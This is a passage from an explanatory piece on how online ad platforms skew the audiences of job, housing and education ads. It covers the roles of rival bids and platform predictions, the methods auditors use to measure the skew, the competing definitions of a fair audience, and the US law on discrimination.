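That conclusion goes too far. Equal prices paid are no better evidence of equal competition here than they were in Lambrecht and Tucker's study. A later check in the same draft found that girls aged 18 and 19 were more expensive to reach than boys of that age. The ad also reached almost as many girls as boys, 47.1 against 47.3 on average. Boys received more impressions only because each boy reached saw the ad more often on average, so the skew didn't keep girls from learning about the school.

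At about half the schools, the ad gave the average salary "for women" instead of the average salary for everyone. This version received about 16% fewer impressions overall, with no significant shift toward girls. *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic bias?* (Cecere, Jean and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the research, reports that a message directed at women tended to reduce the skew but also made the ad less visible.

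Lambrecht and Tucker later found a skew with a different main cause. Latanya Sweeney had earlier shown that Google searches for names common among Black Americans were more likely to bring up ads for criminal background checks. In *Apparent algorithmic discrimination and real-time algorithmic learning in digital search advertising* (2024), Lambrecht and Tucker ran the same ad about government jobs in 865 Google campaigns, each aimed at searches for one full name. After six weeks, 22% of the campaigns for Black names could still show the ad, compared with 11% of those for white names. Click rates were almost identical.

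Google needs to show an ad a number of times before it can rate the ad's quality. Individual Black names are rarer, and campaigns for them averaged 13 impressions, compared with 88 for white names. By the end, Google had rated 95% of the white-name campaigns but only 74% of the Black-name ones. Few people clicked on the ad, so its ratings were always low, and Google usually stopped showing it after rating it. People searching for Black names were therefore more likely to see an ad that Google would have dropped with more data.

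Rivals' bids had some effect here too. When Lambrecht and Tucker controlled for those bids and the number of impressions, the gap fell from 11 percentage points to 6.5. When they also controlled for how often people searched for each name, it fell below 3 points and was no longer significant.

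## Finding out why an audience is skewed

The STEM careers study could not settle why fewer women saw the ad, partly because it used only one ad. An outside auditor, like any advertiser, sees a campaign's settings, its cost and a report on who saw the ad, but not the bids or predictions. The auditor can learn more about the cause by running several versions of the campaign, changing one thing at a time, and checking whether the audience changes too.

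Suppose the college wants to find out why its bookkeeping ad reached 3,000 men and only 1,000 women.

### Measuring the skew

Chance alone can make a small audience lopsided. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali and colleagues allow for this by calculating a 99% confidence interval around the share of men:

( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the share of men in the audience, n is the number of people reached, and z is 2.576. For the college, p is 0.75 and n is 4,000, so the interval runs from 73% to 77%. If the ad had reached only 40 people, 30 of them men, the interval would run from 55% to 88%.

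Confidence intervals should be calculated from the number of people reached, because four showings to one woman are not four independent pieces of evidence. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* counts impressions, so its intervals may be too narrow. Neither method accounts for changes in the market from one day to the next, so Ali and colleagues ran all the ads in an experiment at the same time, and ran several copies of the ad at each budget they tested.

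The auditor also needs a baseline, and the most useful one for finding causes is the make-up of the people the ad could have reached. The job-ads audit defines these as people in the target audience who are qualified for the job and online while the ad is running. If three-quarters of the people using Instagram near the college during those three days were men, prices and predictions would not be needed to explain why three-quarters of the ad's audience were men.

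Only the platform knows who was online. Auditors avoid the problem by comparing two audiences with the same baseline, such as those of two ads that ran together. If the shares of men are p₁ and p₂, they calculate

Z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ),

where p is the share of men in both audiences combined. The difference is significant at the 95% level if Z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Checking whether the two intervals overlap is a cruder test. If they don't, the audiences differ significantly, but audiences whose intervals overlap may differ significantly too.

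### Finding out the sex and race of viewers

Facebook reports the sex of an ad's viewers from their profiles and leaves up to 1% uncategorised. Google takes it from people's settings or infers it from their browsing, and labels everyone else "unknown". Corpus and Koenecke warn that the unknown group is not a random sample. People who leave few traces online tend to be poorer, and people labelled unknown are also more likely to be non-binary. Facebook does not report viewers' race, and LinkedIn reports neither sex nor race.

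Researchers have worked around these gaps with public voter records, which in North Carolina include each voter's name, address, sex and race. Ali and colleagues gave Facebook a list of 400,000 white voters from the media markets around Wilmington and Raleigh, and 400,000 Black voters from other markets, including Charlotte and Greensboro. Facebook reports how many people in each market saw an ad, so the researchers could count a viewer in Raleigh as white and one in Charlotte as Black. They also made a second list with the regions reversed. If an ad reaches more people in Raleigh with both lists, the cause is location, not race.

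The method loses some viewers. About 10% of deliveries in Ali and colleagues' tests were outside the chosen markets, perhaps because people had moved or were travelling. The job-ads audit used the same method to find the sex of LinkedIn users, choosing men from half of North Carolina's counties and women from the other half. LinkedIn matched only about 12% of their names to accounts. It also hid the figures for any county where two or fewer people had seen the ad, so the viewer's sex was unknown for between 31% and 44% of the impressions in one set of runs.

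Few US states publish voters' race. Elsewhere, auditors can estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which starts with the racial make-up of people who share a surname and adjusts for where the person lives. For example, if 40% of people with a surname are Black and 60% are white, and Black people are twice as likely as white people to live in a certain neighbourhood, the odds that someone with that surname who lives there is Black are 40 × 2 to 60 × 1, or a probability of about 57%.

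To build a target audience, an auditor has to assign each person to one group, for instance by labelling people Black if their estimated probability of being Black is above 50%. If everyone labelled Black had a probability of 57%, 43% of them would not be Black. The errors can be larger in real data. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, applied BISG to 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race was on record. At the 50% threshold, 47% of the people labelled Black were white and another 3% belonged to other groups, while 14% of the people labelled white were Black. Raising the threshold to 70% reduced the share of white people among those labelled Black from 47% to 38%, but a higher threshold leaves fewer people to target.

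These errors hide skew. Suppose an auditor runs two ads for equal numbers of Black and white people. The first reaches 8.7% of the Black people and 11.3% of the white people, and the second reaches 10% of each group. Black people then make up 43.5% of the first audience and 50% of the second, a gap of 6.5 percentage points. If the auditor builds the groups with BISG, and BISG errs at the North Carolina rates, the measured gap is only about 2.2 points, because half the people in the "Black" group are not Black. In simulations with about 650 viewers per ad, Imana and colleagues found that an auditor who ignored the errors would miss true gaps of roughly 4 to 13 points.

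They propose that the auditor measure BISG's error rates on people whose race is known, estimate how many viewers of each ad have the wrong label, and adjust the counts. In the simulations, this revealed the gaps that had been missed. But the correction enlarges the chance variation along with the measured gap and doesn't allow for it, so an auditor could find skew where there is none. Using a larger audience is safer. The correction also assumes that delivery depends on people's true race and is unrelated to BISG's mistakes, which may not hold if a platform's predictions rely on where people live. Meta uses BISG, with a 50% threshold, in the system it built to reduce skew.

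### Changing only the budget

If rivals' bids are keeping women out of the college's audience, a larger budget should reach some of them. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali and colleagues tested this by running one ad with daily budgets of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50. They ran it once for all US adults on Facebook and once for people matched to random lists of phone numbers. Men made up over 55% of the audience at very low budgets and under 45% at high ones. The correlation between budget and men's share was −0.88 for the national audience and −0.73 for the phone lists.

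Ali and colleagues conclude that market effects alone can skew an audience. Their result is what the price explanation predicts, but a fixed difference in the ad's appeal could also explain why the audience changed with the budget. This is because a platform buys the best-value impressions first, and value depends on predictions as well as prices. If the platform bought impressions at random, a fixed difference in appeal could not explain the change.

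Suppose rivals bid the same for men and women, between $0 and $10 CPM, but Meta predicts that men are twice as likely to click. The college's software might bid $4 for men and $2 for women and win 400 impressions from men and 200 from women, making the audience 67% men. With a budget large enough to bid $20 for men and $10 for women, it would win every slot and the audience would be balanced. Both results would be the same if predicted click rates were equal but rivals bid twice as much for women. The budget test can therefore show that one group offers less value per dollar, but not whether its price or its predicted response is the cause.

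Ali and colleagues told Facebook to optimize for clicks in their experiments unless they noted otherwise. The college could improve the test by choosing reach as its objective instead. This should remove predicted clicks from the bid, although the ad's quality score could still differ between men and women.

A larger budget also gives the platform more responses to learn from, which may change its predictions, and pacing may change when the ad appears. If the target audience is small, a larger budget may lead the platform to run out of new men to reach and start showing the ad again to men who have already seen it. This lowers men's share of reach even if their share of impressions stays the same.

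One or more of these may have affected the result. Even $50 a day buys a tiny fraction of the ad slots among American adults, so in the evenly spread market described earlier, the skew would be the same at $50 as at $1. With long-tailed prices, the skew would shrink gradually as the budget rose, but a fall of more than ten points across such small budgets seems too large for rivals' bids alone to explain. The final share of men, below 50%, is less surprising. Women made up 54% of Facebook's American users in Lambrecht and Tucker's data, so an audience that matched the users would be 46% men.

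### Running different ads at the same time

To test for a prediction effect, an auditor keeps the budget and target audience the same and changes the ad. If the college runs its bookkeeping ad at the same time as one for a welding course, both ads face the same rivals and the same people are online for both. Any difference between their audiences must then come from how the platform or viewers respond to each ad's content.

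Ali and colleagues began with ads about bodybuilding and cosmetics. Neither ad targeted men or women, but the first reached an audience that was over 75% men on average and the second reached one that was over 90% women. To find out which part of the ads mattered, the researchers removed the pictures and words, leaving only links to bodybuilding.com and elle.com. The bodybuilding ad's audience was then 48% men and the cosmetics ad's was 40% men. Adding the text and headlines made little difference, but adding the pictures changed those shares to 91% and 5%.

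The skew was present from the start, which counts against the explanation that the platform learned it from early viewers, with men clicking more on one ad and women on the other. When Ali and colleagues swapped the pictures after about six and a half hours, the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour, without any significant change in click rates.

In a further test, they ruled out viewers' reactions to the pictures as the cause of the skew. They took five pictures likely to appeal to men and five likely to appeal to women, and made a 98% transparent copy of each. People saw the copies as white squares, but software could still read the data in them. They ran these 20 pictures and five blank ones as ads with the same words and link. Among all US users, men made up about 58% of the audience for the ads with masculine pictures and about 44% for those with feminine pictures. On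 the phone lists, the figures were 43% and 39%. The transparent copies had nearly the same audiences as the originals.

Facebook was therefore very probably classifying the pictures automatically and using the results to decide who saw the ads. Ali and colleagues used a reach objective in this test because Facebook raised the pictures' contrast under a click objective, which made them visible. Predictions can evidently skew an audience even when the advertiser asks only for people to see the ad, and the simple bidding model leaves out this effect.

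The researchers then advertised 11 kinds of job to the same list of North Carolina voters, about half of them white and half Black. They used five pictures for each job, four with people of different races and sexes and one with nobody in it. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi jobs.

Because the ads ran together, competition for women could not have produced such different results. The figures for race are less certain than those for sex, because in this test all the white voters lived in one set of media markets and all the Black voters in another. If people around Charlotte are more interested in taxi work than people around Raleigh, the results would show this as a racial difference. Ali and colleagues avoided the problem in their housing ads by reversing the regions, and still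 found audiences that ranged from 51% to over 72% Black.

Tests in Europe have found similar patterns. Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an October 2026 interview, describes how the human rights group Global Witness placed real job ads on Facebook with neutral words and pictures. Ads for electricians and mechanics went mostly to men, and ads for teachers and hairdressers went mostly to women. Berty Bannor, a lawyer for the organisation that brought the Dutch complaint, says Meta acknowledged at a hearing that its algorithm uses sex, age, interests and location, among other data, to choose who sees an ad. This is one side's account, but it fits the experimental evidence for a prediction effect.

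### Differences between ads in ordinary campaigns

Researchers chose these ads to provoke a difference, so the results don't show how common such differences are. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) examines 181,890 tests in which advertisers compared two or more campaigns on Meta. Several of the paper's authors work for Meta, which gave them access to 86 measures of each viewer, including sex, age and the data Meta uses to rank ads.

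In these comparisons, known as A/B tests, Meta randomly decides which campaign each person may see, but its delivery system still chooses who sees the ad within each group. About 25% of the differences between audiences were statistically significant, compared with the 5% that chance would produce. About 22% were larger than 0.2 standard deviations, a gap of about 10 percentage points for a trait that half the audience has. As a check, Burtch and colleagues looked at 3,204 tests that compared people who could see a campaign with people Meta withheld it from. Both groups go through the same delivery process, and only 0.16% of the differences between them were larger than 0.2 standard deviations.

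Many of the A/B tests compared campaigns with different budgets, goals or targeting, so the ads' content did not cause all the differences in audience. When Burtch and colleagues kept only tests whose campaigns had identical settings, they found no imbalance. This seems to contradict Ali and colleagues' findings, but only three tests met the strictest standard, and a search covering two years found just 17 more. Advertisers may also have been comparing similar ads for the same product, which the delivery system would probably show to similar audiences.

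The most useful finding for auditors is that if Meta chooses where ads appear, it may show one mainly on Instagram and another mainly on Facebook, which have different users. Burtch and colleagues recommend setting the placement by hand, but Meta plans to stop advertisers choosing which of its apps carry their ads, which would make this harder.

### A skew that both ads share

Comparing two ads that run at the same time cannot detect the effect of rivals' bids, because the comparison cancels it out. In the simple market described earlier, the ratio of men to women in an ad's audience is s / ρ, where s is the price ratio and ρ is the response ratio the platform predicts. The price ratio is the same for both ads, so dividing one ad's audience ratio by the other's removes s and leaves only the difference in predictions.

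Suppose Meta predicts that men and women are equally likely to respond to the bookkeeping ad, but that men are twice as likely as women to respond to the welding ad. The audiences depend on what rivals bid:

| Rivals' bids for women, relative to men | Men's share, bookkeeping | Men's share, welding | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 67% | 17 |
| 2 times as high | 67% | 80% | 13 |
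| 8 times as high | 89% | 94% | 5 |

In every row, the ratio of men to women is twice as high for the welding ad, which correctly reflects the predictions. The gap in percentage points gets smaller as women become more expensive, even though the predictions stay the same. Auditors usually report this gap, so they may underestimate a prediction effect in a market that is already badly skewed. (The cancellation is only approximate in real markets, where two ads with the same budget may still bid at different levels.)

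If the second ad were for an evening accounting course, and Meta made the same predictions for it as for the bookkeeping ad, the gap would be zero in every row. The auditor would find no bias in the platform's predictions, even if both audiences were 89% men.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) explicitly accept this consequence in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*. If both of their ads reached an audience that was 60% Black because other advertisers were bidding more for white people, they would not count this as bias in the delivery algorithm. That is reasonable for a study of what a platform's algorithm does with an ad's content, but a result of "no bias" is not evidence that the audience was balanced.

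### Pairing similar openings

Ads for lumberjacks and cashiers may reach different people because those people differ in skills or interests. A platform could defend the difference in the United States, where employers may legally prefer people with qualifications that a job genuinely requires. The job-ads audit therefore compared pairs of openings with similar requirements at employers with different workforces. Its hypothesis was that a platform that had learned from past hiring would show each ad to more of the people who already did that job.

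Besides the two delivery companies described earlier, the audit compared ads for software engineering jobs at Nvidia and Netflix, and for sales jobs at a jeweller and a car dealer. Women held 35% of technical jobs at Netflix and perhaps as few as 14% at Nvidia. They hold 62% of sales jobs in jewellery shops but only 18% at car dealerships. Each of the three pairs of ads ran on three audiences, with neutral words and pictures. On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a significant skew that matched the gender differences between the existing workforces. On LinkedIn, only one of the nine showed a significant skew, and it was barely significant.

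The LinkedIn result is weaker than it looks. In one run, women received 54% of the impressions for the Instacart delivery job and 49% of those for the Domino's one, a gap in the expected direction. But each ad had fewer than 500 impressions where the viewer's sex was known, so a gap had to exceed about 6.5 points to be statistically significant. In the pair of sales job ads run on the same audience, women's share was about 6 points higher for the car dealer, the opposite of the expected direction. The mixed directions suggest chance, but the samples were too small to rule out a moderate skew.

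On Facebook, the audit also ran the ads again with reach as the goal instead of conversions (actions such as applying for a job). The gaps shrank but remained significant in at least two of the three runs for each kind of job, so the advertiser's choice of goal seems to explain only some of the skew. Like the result with transparent pictures, this shows that asking for reach does not remove a prediction effect.

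The education audit applied the same idea to race. Black students make up 25% of enrolment at for-profit colleges in the United States and 14% at public ones, and critics have accused for-profit colleges of targeting Black students with costly courses that lead to poor jobs. Imana and colleagues paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones that also offered online degrees and admitted around half or more of their applicants. They ran the ads on Meta between April 2023 and April 2024, when Meta was introducing its correction for housing, job and credit ads but not for education ads.

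In the first tests, the ads had matching headlines and showed only a campus or logo. Imana and colleagues tested each pair of ads on two lists of voters, and the second list swapped the regions the two races were drawn from. The for-profit ad reached a larger share of Black people in all six tests, and the difference was significant in five. The gaps grew when they used pictures of students from the colleges' real ads. For Strayer University and Colorado State University, the gap was 7 percentage points in one of the neutral tests and 11 with the realistic ads. The colleges' choice of pictures evidently added to the skew.

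They also tested three private colleges that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. In one comparison, the audience was 52% Black for DeVry University's ad and 44% Black for Colorado State's. Seeing such an ad more often may be harmful, so a skew toward a disadvantaged group does not always benefit that group.

These pairs make it hard to attribute the skew to differences in qualifications, but they don't rule out differences in interest. Women may make up a larger share of the people who would respond to an ad from Instacart than to one from Domino's, perhaps because they know more people who work at Instacart. If so, Facebook's predictions could be accurate and still reproduce the gender split of the existing workforce. The auditors call this discrimination because the law protects equal access to jobs and education whether or not a stereotype predicts clicks. Someone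 who wants to know the cause would still have to find out whether the predictions were accurate.

A campaign's own click rates can't easily separate the two, because the auction can distort those rates, as it did in Baumann's simulation. An auditor would need click rates from people chosen at random from each group rather than by the delivery system. A survey could be a rough substitute, as in the STEM study, but what people say they would click on may differ from what they actually click on.

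### How much is price and how much is prediction

None of these studies measures how much of a single ad's skew comes from prices and how much comes from predictions. But their results allow a rough comparison if we measure each skew by the ratio of men to women, or of Black people to white people.

When Ali and colleagues changed the budget, men's share fell from over 55% to under 45%, so the ratio of men to women fell by a factor of at least 1.5. That ratio differed by a factor of about 50 between the lumber and cashier ads. When ads fit strong stereotypes, predictions about content can therefore matter far more than a change of budget. The two effects seem closer in size when the advertised opportunities are more alike. In the comparison of DeVry and Colorado State, the ratio of Black to white viewers differed by a factor of about 1.4.

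These figures come from different audiences, years and groups, and none of them measures all of either effect. The budget test measures only the skew that disappears between budgets of $1 and $50, and some of that may come from predictions. A comparison of two ads measures how much the predictions differ between them, so it misses any mistake the platform makes about both.

Responsibility is also better divided in ratios than in percentage points. In the market where rivals bid twice as much for women, the welding ad's audience is 80% men. That is four men for every woman, and price and prediction each contribute a factor of two. In percentage points, the contributions don't add up to the whole skew. Men's share would fall by 13 points, to 67%, if rivals bid equally for both sexes or if Meta predicted equal response rates. Those two effects total 26 points, but the audience is 30 points above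 an even split, because each effect is larger when the other is absent.

An outside auditor could get closer to an answer like this by running several ads at several budgets at the same time, with reach as the goal and a blank ad for comparison. But the auditor still wouldn't know who was online or what rivals bid. Meta could do much better with its own records. It could take every auction that the college's ad entered, give men and women the same average predicted response, and recalculate which auctions the ad would have won. Repeating the calculation with the original predictions, but with rival bids made equal for men and women, would show how much of the skew was due to price.

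## Deciding what audience is fair and who must secure it

Auditors measure skew against a baseline, and choosing the baseline is a decision about fairness. It makes little sense to ask whether the college or Meta should change the audience of the college's bookkeeping ad until someone decides what that audience should have been.

### Five targets for one campaign

Suppose the college has $60 and pays $5.00 per 1,000 impressions for men and $7.50 for women, as in its original results. To keep the sums simple, assume that these prices stay fixed however many impressions it buys and that each person sees the ad once.

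Men make up 48% of the adults within twenty miles and 55% of the eligible audience. Meta's 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department defines the eligible audience as the people who fit an ad's targeting and saw any ad on Meta in the past 30 days. Of the 20,000 people in that audience who meet the course's entry requirement, 40% are men.

| Target | Men's share | Men reached | Women reached | Total |
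|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal money spent on each sex | 60% | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Shares of the eligible audience | 55% | 5,390 | 4,410 | 9,800 |
| Equal numbers | 50% | 4,800 | 4,800 | 9,600 |
| Shares of the local population | 48% | 4,570 | 4,950 | 9,520 |
| Equal chances for qualified people | 40% | 3,690 | 5,540 | 9,230 |

A campaign that meets one of these targets misses the other four. The college's original campaign spent $30 on each sex, so it met the target of equal spending. But equal spending does not correct for differences in price. If women cost three times as much to reach as men, it would produce an audience that was 75% men.

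Showing an ad to equal numbers of men and women is easy to check, but on a platform where only 20% of users are women, it would give each woman four times a man's chance of seeing the ad. Matching the local population makes sense for a public body with a duty to every resident, but the platform's ads then have to compensate for its mix of users. Matching the eligible audience gives eligible men and women the same chance and makes the platform responsible only for what it controls. But the advertiser's targeting defines that audience, so if the advertiser excluded most women, matching it would still leave them out.

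Under the last target, 46% of qualified men and 46% of qualified women see the ad. To meet it this way, the platform must know who is qualified and show the ad only to them. If it can't tell who is qualified and picks people at random within each sex, a qualified man has the same chance of seeing the ad as any other man. Giving qualified men and women equal chances then again produces an audience that is 55% men.

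### Why the formal definitions conflict

Computer scientists have given names to targets of this kind. Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery*, compare several, including these three:

- Statistical parity: the ad reaches the same proportion of each group.
- Equality of opportunity: among people who would click on the ad, it reaches the same proportion of each group.
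- Predictive parity: the people who see the ad click on it at the same rate in each group.

The 55% target is statistical parity within the eligible audience. Equality of opportunity resembles the target for qualified people, but it uses "would click" in place of "is qualified". That is a poor substitute if capable people don't click because they doubt that the job is for them.

A short calculation shows why a platform usually can't meet all three. Let a be the proportion of a group that sees the ad, b the proportion that would click if they saw it, and t the proportion of those would-be clickers who do see it. The click rate among viewers is then

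c = t × b / a.

If men and women differ in interest (b), then a, t and c can't all be the same for both groups unless the ad reaches nobody who would click.

The price effect is easier to deal with. If men and women are equally interested and differ only in how much rivals bid for them, b is the same for both, and the three definitions are compatible. In simulations of this case, Baumann and colleagues found that enforcing any one of them also satisfied the other two, and the cost was the same whichever was enforced. Choosing between definitions is therefore hard mainly when the skew comes from differences in response. But predictive parity is still a poor test for a price effect. The college's ad met it, because men and women clicked at the same rate, and still went mostly to men.

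### The case for leaving the skew alone

An auction gives scarce attention to whoever values it most. *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* (2020) notes that, in a simple model, showing each user the ad with the highest value maximises total welfare. Suppose a shop values 1,000 showings to women at $12 and the college values them at $4. A rule that gives them to the college loses $8 of value. The shop bids that much because it expects women to buy, so its customers lose something too. Revenue from such bids also helps pay for free services. On this view, the high price of women's attention is a sign that many advertisers have something women want.

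Correcting the skew can also reduce the number of people who see the ad. In the table, moving from equal spending to equal numbers adds 800 women and removes 1,200 men, so 400 fewer people learn about a free course. The loss can be more serious in other campaigns. Baumann and colleagues cite work by Allison Koenecke and others on ads for SNAP, the American programme that helps low-income families buy food. Ads for Spanish speakers cost more than ads for English speakers, so shifting money toward Spanish speakers reduces the number of people the campaign can inform and enrol. Someone who cared only about getting food to as many families as possible might reasonably accept the skew.

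Where response rates differ, parity also reduces clicks. If women clicked on the college's ad half as often as men, at 0.5% against 1%, spending equally on men and women would bring 80 clicks, while showing the ad to equal numbers of each would bring 72. Baumann and colleagues simulated a much larger difference, with an average click probability of 4.8% for men and 0.5% for women, and assumed the platform could earn as much from showing other ads to women as to men. Statistical parity cost the platform 4% of its earnings from the slots in which the opportunity ad competed, and predictive parity cost it about 0.01%.

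Enforcing equality of opportunity lost almost no clicks, so someone worried about lost clicks has a reason to prefer it to statistical parity, but little reason to oppose every correction. The losses also depend on the assumed click rates. Baumann and colleagues found much larger losses when more people were interested in the ad and the groups differed more.

### When parity helps nobody

Worse, the platform could achieve parity by showing the ad to fewer men and no more women. Derek Parfit and other philosophers have discussed this problem as the levelling-down objection to equality, which holds that it is hard to say what has been gained if equality makes some people worse off and nobody better off.

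Baumann and colleagues show how this can happen in the model described earlier, in which the platform earns 0.2 per click on an opportunity ad and weighs that against what another ad would earn. For a man, the other ad is worth 0.03. For a woman it is worth more, because rivals want to reach women. Call that amount w. Men and women have the same pattern of interest, so under parity the platform applies one cutoff, p, to everyone's chance of clicking. Lowering the cutoff slightly adds one man and one woman. Together they bring in 0.4p and displace ads worth 0.03 + w, so the most profitable cutoff is

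p = (0.03 + w) / 0.4.

The model's assumptions then give these audiences, for 1,000 men and 1,000 women:

| Value of the other ad for a woman | No rule | Parity | Parity with the total held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91 men, 34 women | 55 of each | 62 of each |
| 0.4 | 91 men, 0 women | 0 of each | 45 of each |

When women are moderately more expensive to reach, parity does help them, since 21 more women see the ad, though 36 fewer men do. When w is 0.4, even a guaranteed click from a woman earns only 0.2, so each pair of viewers loses money and the platform shows the ad to nobody. Parity then takes the ad away from 91 men without giving it to any women. In the simulations, the platform stopped showing the ad once w reached about 0.353.

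The last column shows the remedy Baumann and colleagues propose, which requires the platform to keep the total number of impressions the same. Women then gain impressions whenever men lose them, and the platform bears the cost by giving up more profitable ads. Baumann and colleagues warn that the platform could pass this cost on to advertisers unless regulators prevent it. Imana and colleagues criticise Meta's settlement for having no such safeguard.

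The model probably exaggerates the danger because it gives every woman the same alternative value. In a real market, some women's slots are cheap, and a platform could buy those first. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the real costs might be lower for this reason. Using auction data from Yahoo!, Celis and colleagues found they could give each advertiser even coverage of different types of user with only a minor loss of revenue. The objection is a weak reason to do nothing, but it does support protecting the total as well as the shares.

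### What people want to see

Men and women may also want different ads, and a rule that ignores this could leave both worse off. Kim, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Informed Fairness*, develop this argument from individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. Let π(i) be the chances that person i has of each outcome. Let D measure how much two people's chances differ, and let d measure how much the people themselves differ for the purpose at hand, such as in their qualifications for a job. Individual fairness then requires, for every pair of people,

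D(π(i), π(j)) ≤ d(i, j).

An ordinary auction easily breaks this rule, because a small difference between the bids for two similar people can give them entirely different ads.

Kim and colleagues describe a university that arranges job interviews for three equally qualified students, each of whom prefers a different one of three employers. The university could give all three their first choice, but individual fairness forbids this because it requires equally qualified students to have the same chances of meeting each employer. A university that had to treat everyone alike might well give them all whatever the majority preferred, which would override the wishes of the minority the rule was meant to protect.

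An older standard, envy-freeness, allows everyone to get their favourite outcome, since it requires only that nobody prefers someone else's outcome to their own. But it is too strict in another way. If a fourth student with much lower grades wants the same interview as one of the first three, the university can't refuse only that student, however few places there are.

Kim and colleagues propose a rule between the two. For each pair of people, i and j, there must be some alternative outcome p that person i could have had, such that

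D(p, π(j)) ≤ d(i, j), and i likes π(i) at least as much as p.

A person may receive something different from what a similar person receives, as long as they like it at least as much as something that equal treatment would have given them. Every arrangement that satisfies individual fairness or envy-freeness also satisfies this rule. Kim and colleagues prove that the best total welfare under this rule can exceed the best under individual fairness by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of people or of possible outcomes.

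This is the best argument against a flat requirement of equal shares, because it rests on the interests of the people the requirement is meant to protect. If women who could take the bookkeeping course would rather see something else, showing them the course ad doesn't help them. But the argument justifies only a skew that follows people's preferences, and a platform would need to know what those preferences are.

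### Why opportunities are different

Rival advertisers' bids are not preferences of this kind. Suppose a man and a woman are equally suited to the course, so that d is zero. He sees the course ad, but she sees an ad for picture frames because the frame shop bid more. Equal treatment would have shown her the course ad too, so under Kim and colleagues' rule the result is fair only if she likes the frame ad at least as much, and she was never asked which ad she preferred. In the STEM careers test, fewer women than men saw the ad, although the women who saw it clicked on it more often than the men did.

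The economic argument has a similar gap, because a bid reflects what the advertiser expects to earn from an impression. The frame shop's bid reflects its expected profit, but the college's bid doesn't reflect what a bookkeeping qualification would be worth to the woman, since the course is free and the college takes no share of her later wages. Economists call a benefit that falls outside the deal an externality. When much of the benefit is external, the highest bid is a poor guide to the best use of the slot. A shop's profit on household goods justifies charging another shop more for the same slot, but it doesn't justify women hearing about fewer jobs.

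The two ads also differ in how much a person loses by missing them. A woman who doesn't see the frame shop's ad this evening will see dozens of other ads for household goods this week. If she misses an ad for a job vacancy that closes on Friday, or for a flat with an affordable rent, the opportunity may be gone.

A low click rate is weaker evidence of people's preferences when an ad offers an opportunity, such as a job, than when it sells a product. Baumann and colleagues point out that people who don't see openings in a field are less likely to look for work there, so a low response can result from earlier skew. *Algorithmic Bias?* cites research in which women who applied for academic STEM jobs were more likely than men to be hired, and suggests that mistaken ideas about those careers may keep women from applying. If so, an ad could do the most good for people who were unlikely to click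 on it.

This reply covers ads for jobs, housing, credit and public services. It gives no reason to balance the audience for picture frame ads. It also applies only if people benefit from seeing the ad, which they don't when the ad is for a predatory loan.

The SNAP case remains difficult because when the agency pays more to reach Spanish speakers, it reaches fewer of the other families who need food. According to Baumann and colleagues, Koenecke's research found broad public support for putting fairness ahead of efficiency in ad delivery, but that support doesn't tell us what the agency owes the families it no longer reaches. The dilemma is hardest for the kind of advertiser Corpus and Koenecke had in mind, a public body with little money and a commitment to reaching everyone. It would largely disappear if the platform paid the extra cost. At the prices in the first table, the college would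 need $62.50 to reach 5,000 men and 5,000 women, so Meta could balance the audience and keep the total at 10,000 by giving up $2.50.

For job, housing and credit ads, the most defensible general target is therefore that the people shown the ad match the make-up of the eligible audience, with a guarantee that their total number won't fall. This target treats men and women on the platform alike and doesn't depend on click rates. Where reliable data on qualifications exist, giving qualified people an equal chance of seeing the ad would be better. A public service should aim to match the make-up of the population it serves, and may need other media to reach people who don't use the platform.

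### Responsibility when nobody intended the result

American employment discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact, as Lambrecht and Tucker explain with reference to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently on a prohibited ground such as sex, as when an employer advertises a job only to men. Disparate impact means using a practice that appears neutral but has a particularly negative effect on one group, even without any intention to discriminate. If an employer asks for the most clicks for its money and its ad reaches mostly men, that could at most be a case of disparate impact.

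Most early efforts to stop discrimination in online ads addressed deliberate exclusion. *Discrimination through optimization* recounts that in 2016 ProPublica reporters placed housing ads on Facebook that excluded users with particular "ethnic affinities". Facebook banned some of these options, and in 2019 it agreed with civil rights groups to remove targeting by age, sex and certain kinds of location from ads for housing, jobs and credit. Anadolu Ajansı reports that Facebook later extended these limits to Canada and the European Union.

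The limits control what advertisers may select, so they can't prevent a skew that arises later, during delivery. They don't fully prevent skewed selection either. Baumann and colleagues note that an advertiser can still choose interests that are more common in one group, or upload a list of people in which one group is overrepresented.

These rules also leave retailers free to target women, which makes women expensive to reach. Job advertisers have to compete with those retailers but may not adjust their own targeting by sex. Even before the 2019 agreement, Lambrecht and Tucker tried to balance the STEM ad's audience by running separate campaigns for men and women. Facebook rejected the campaigns because aiming a job ad at one sex doesn't comply with federal law, so a rule against excluding women blocked an attempt to show the ad to more of them.

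Lambrecht and Tucker found the law unclear on how employment rules apply to targeted advertising, and on whether those rules would forbid a firm from using targeting to show more jobs to a protected group. They suggest that platforms could offer a setting that distributes a particular campaign equally across chosen groups, so that the advertiser would never have to select an audience by sex.

Federal enforcement has since become less likely. In April 2025, President Trump issued an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, directing agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. Private parties can still sue under Title VII, which an executive order can't repeal. State and local laws also remain. In February 2025, the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation, sued Meta under the District of Columbia's laws, alleging that Meta showed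 ads for for-profit colleges disproportionately to Black users.

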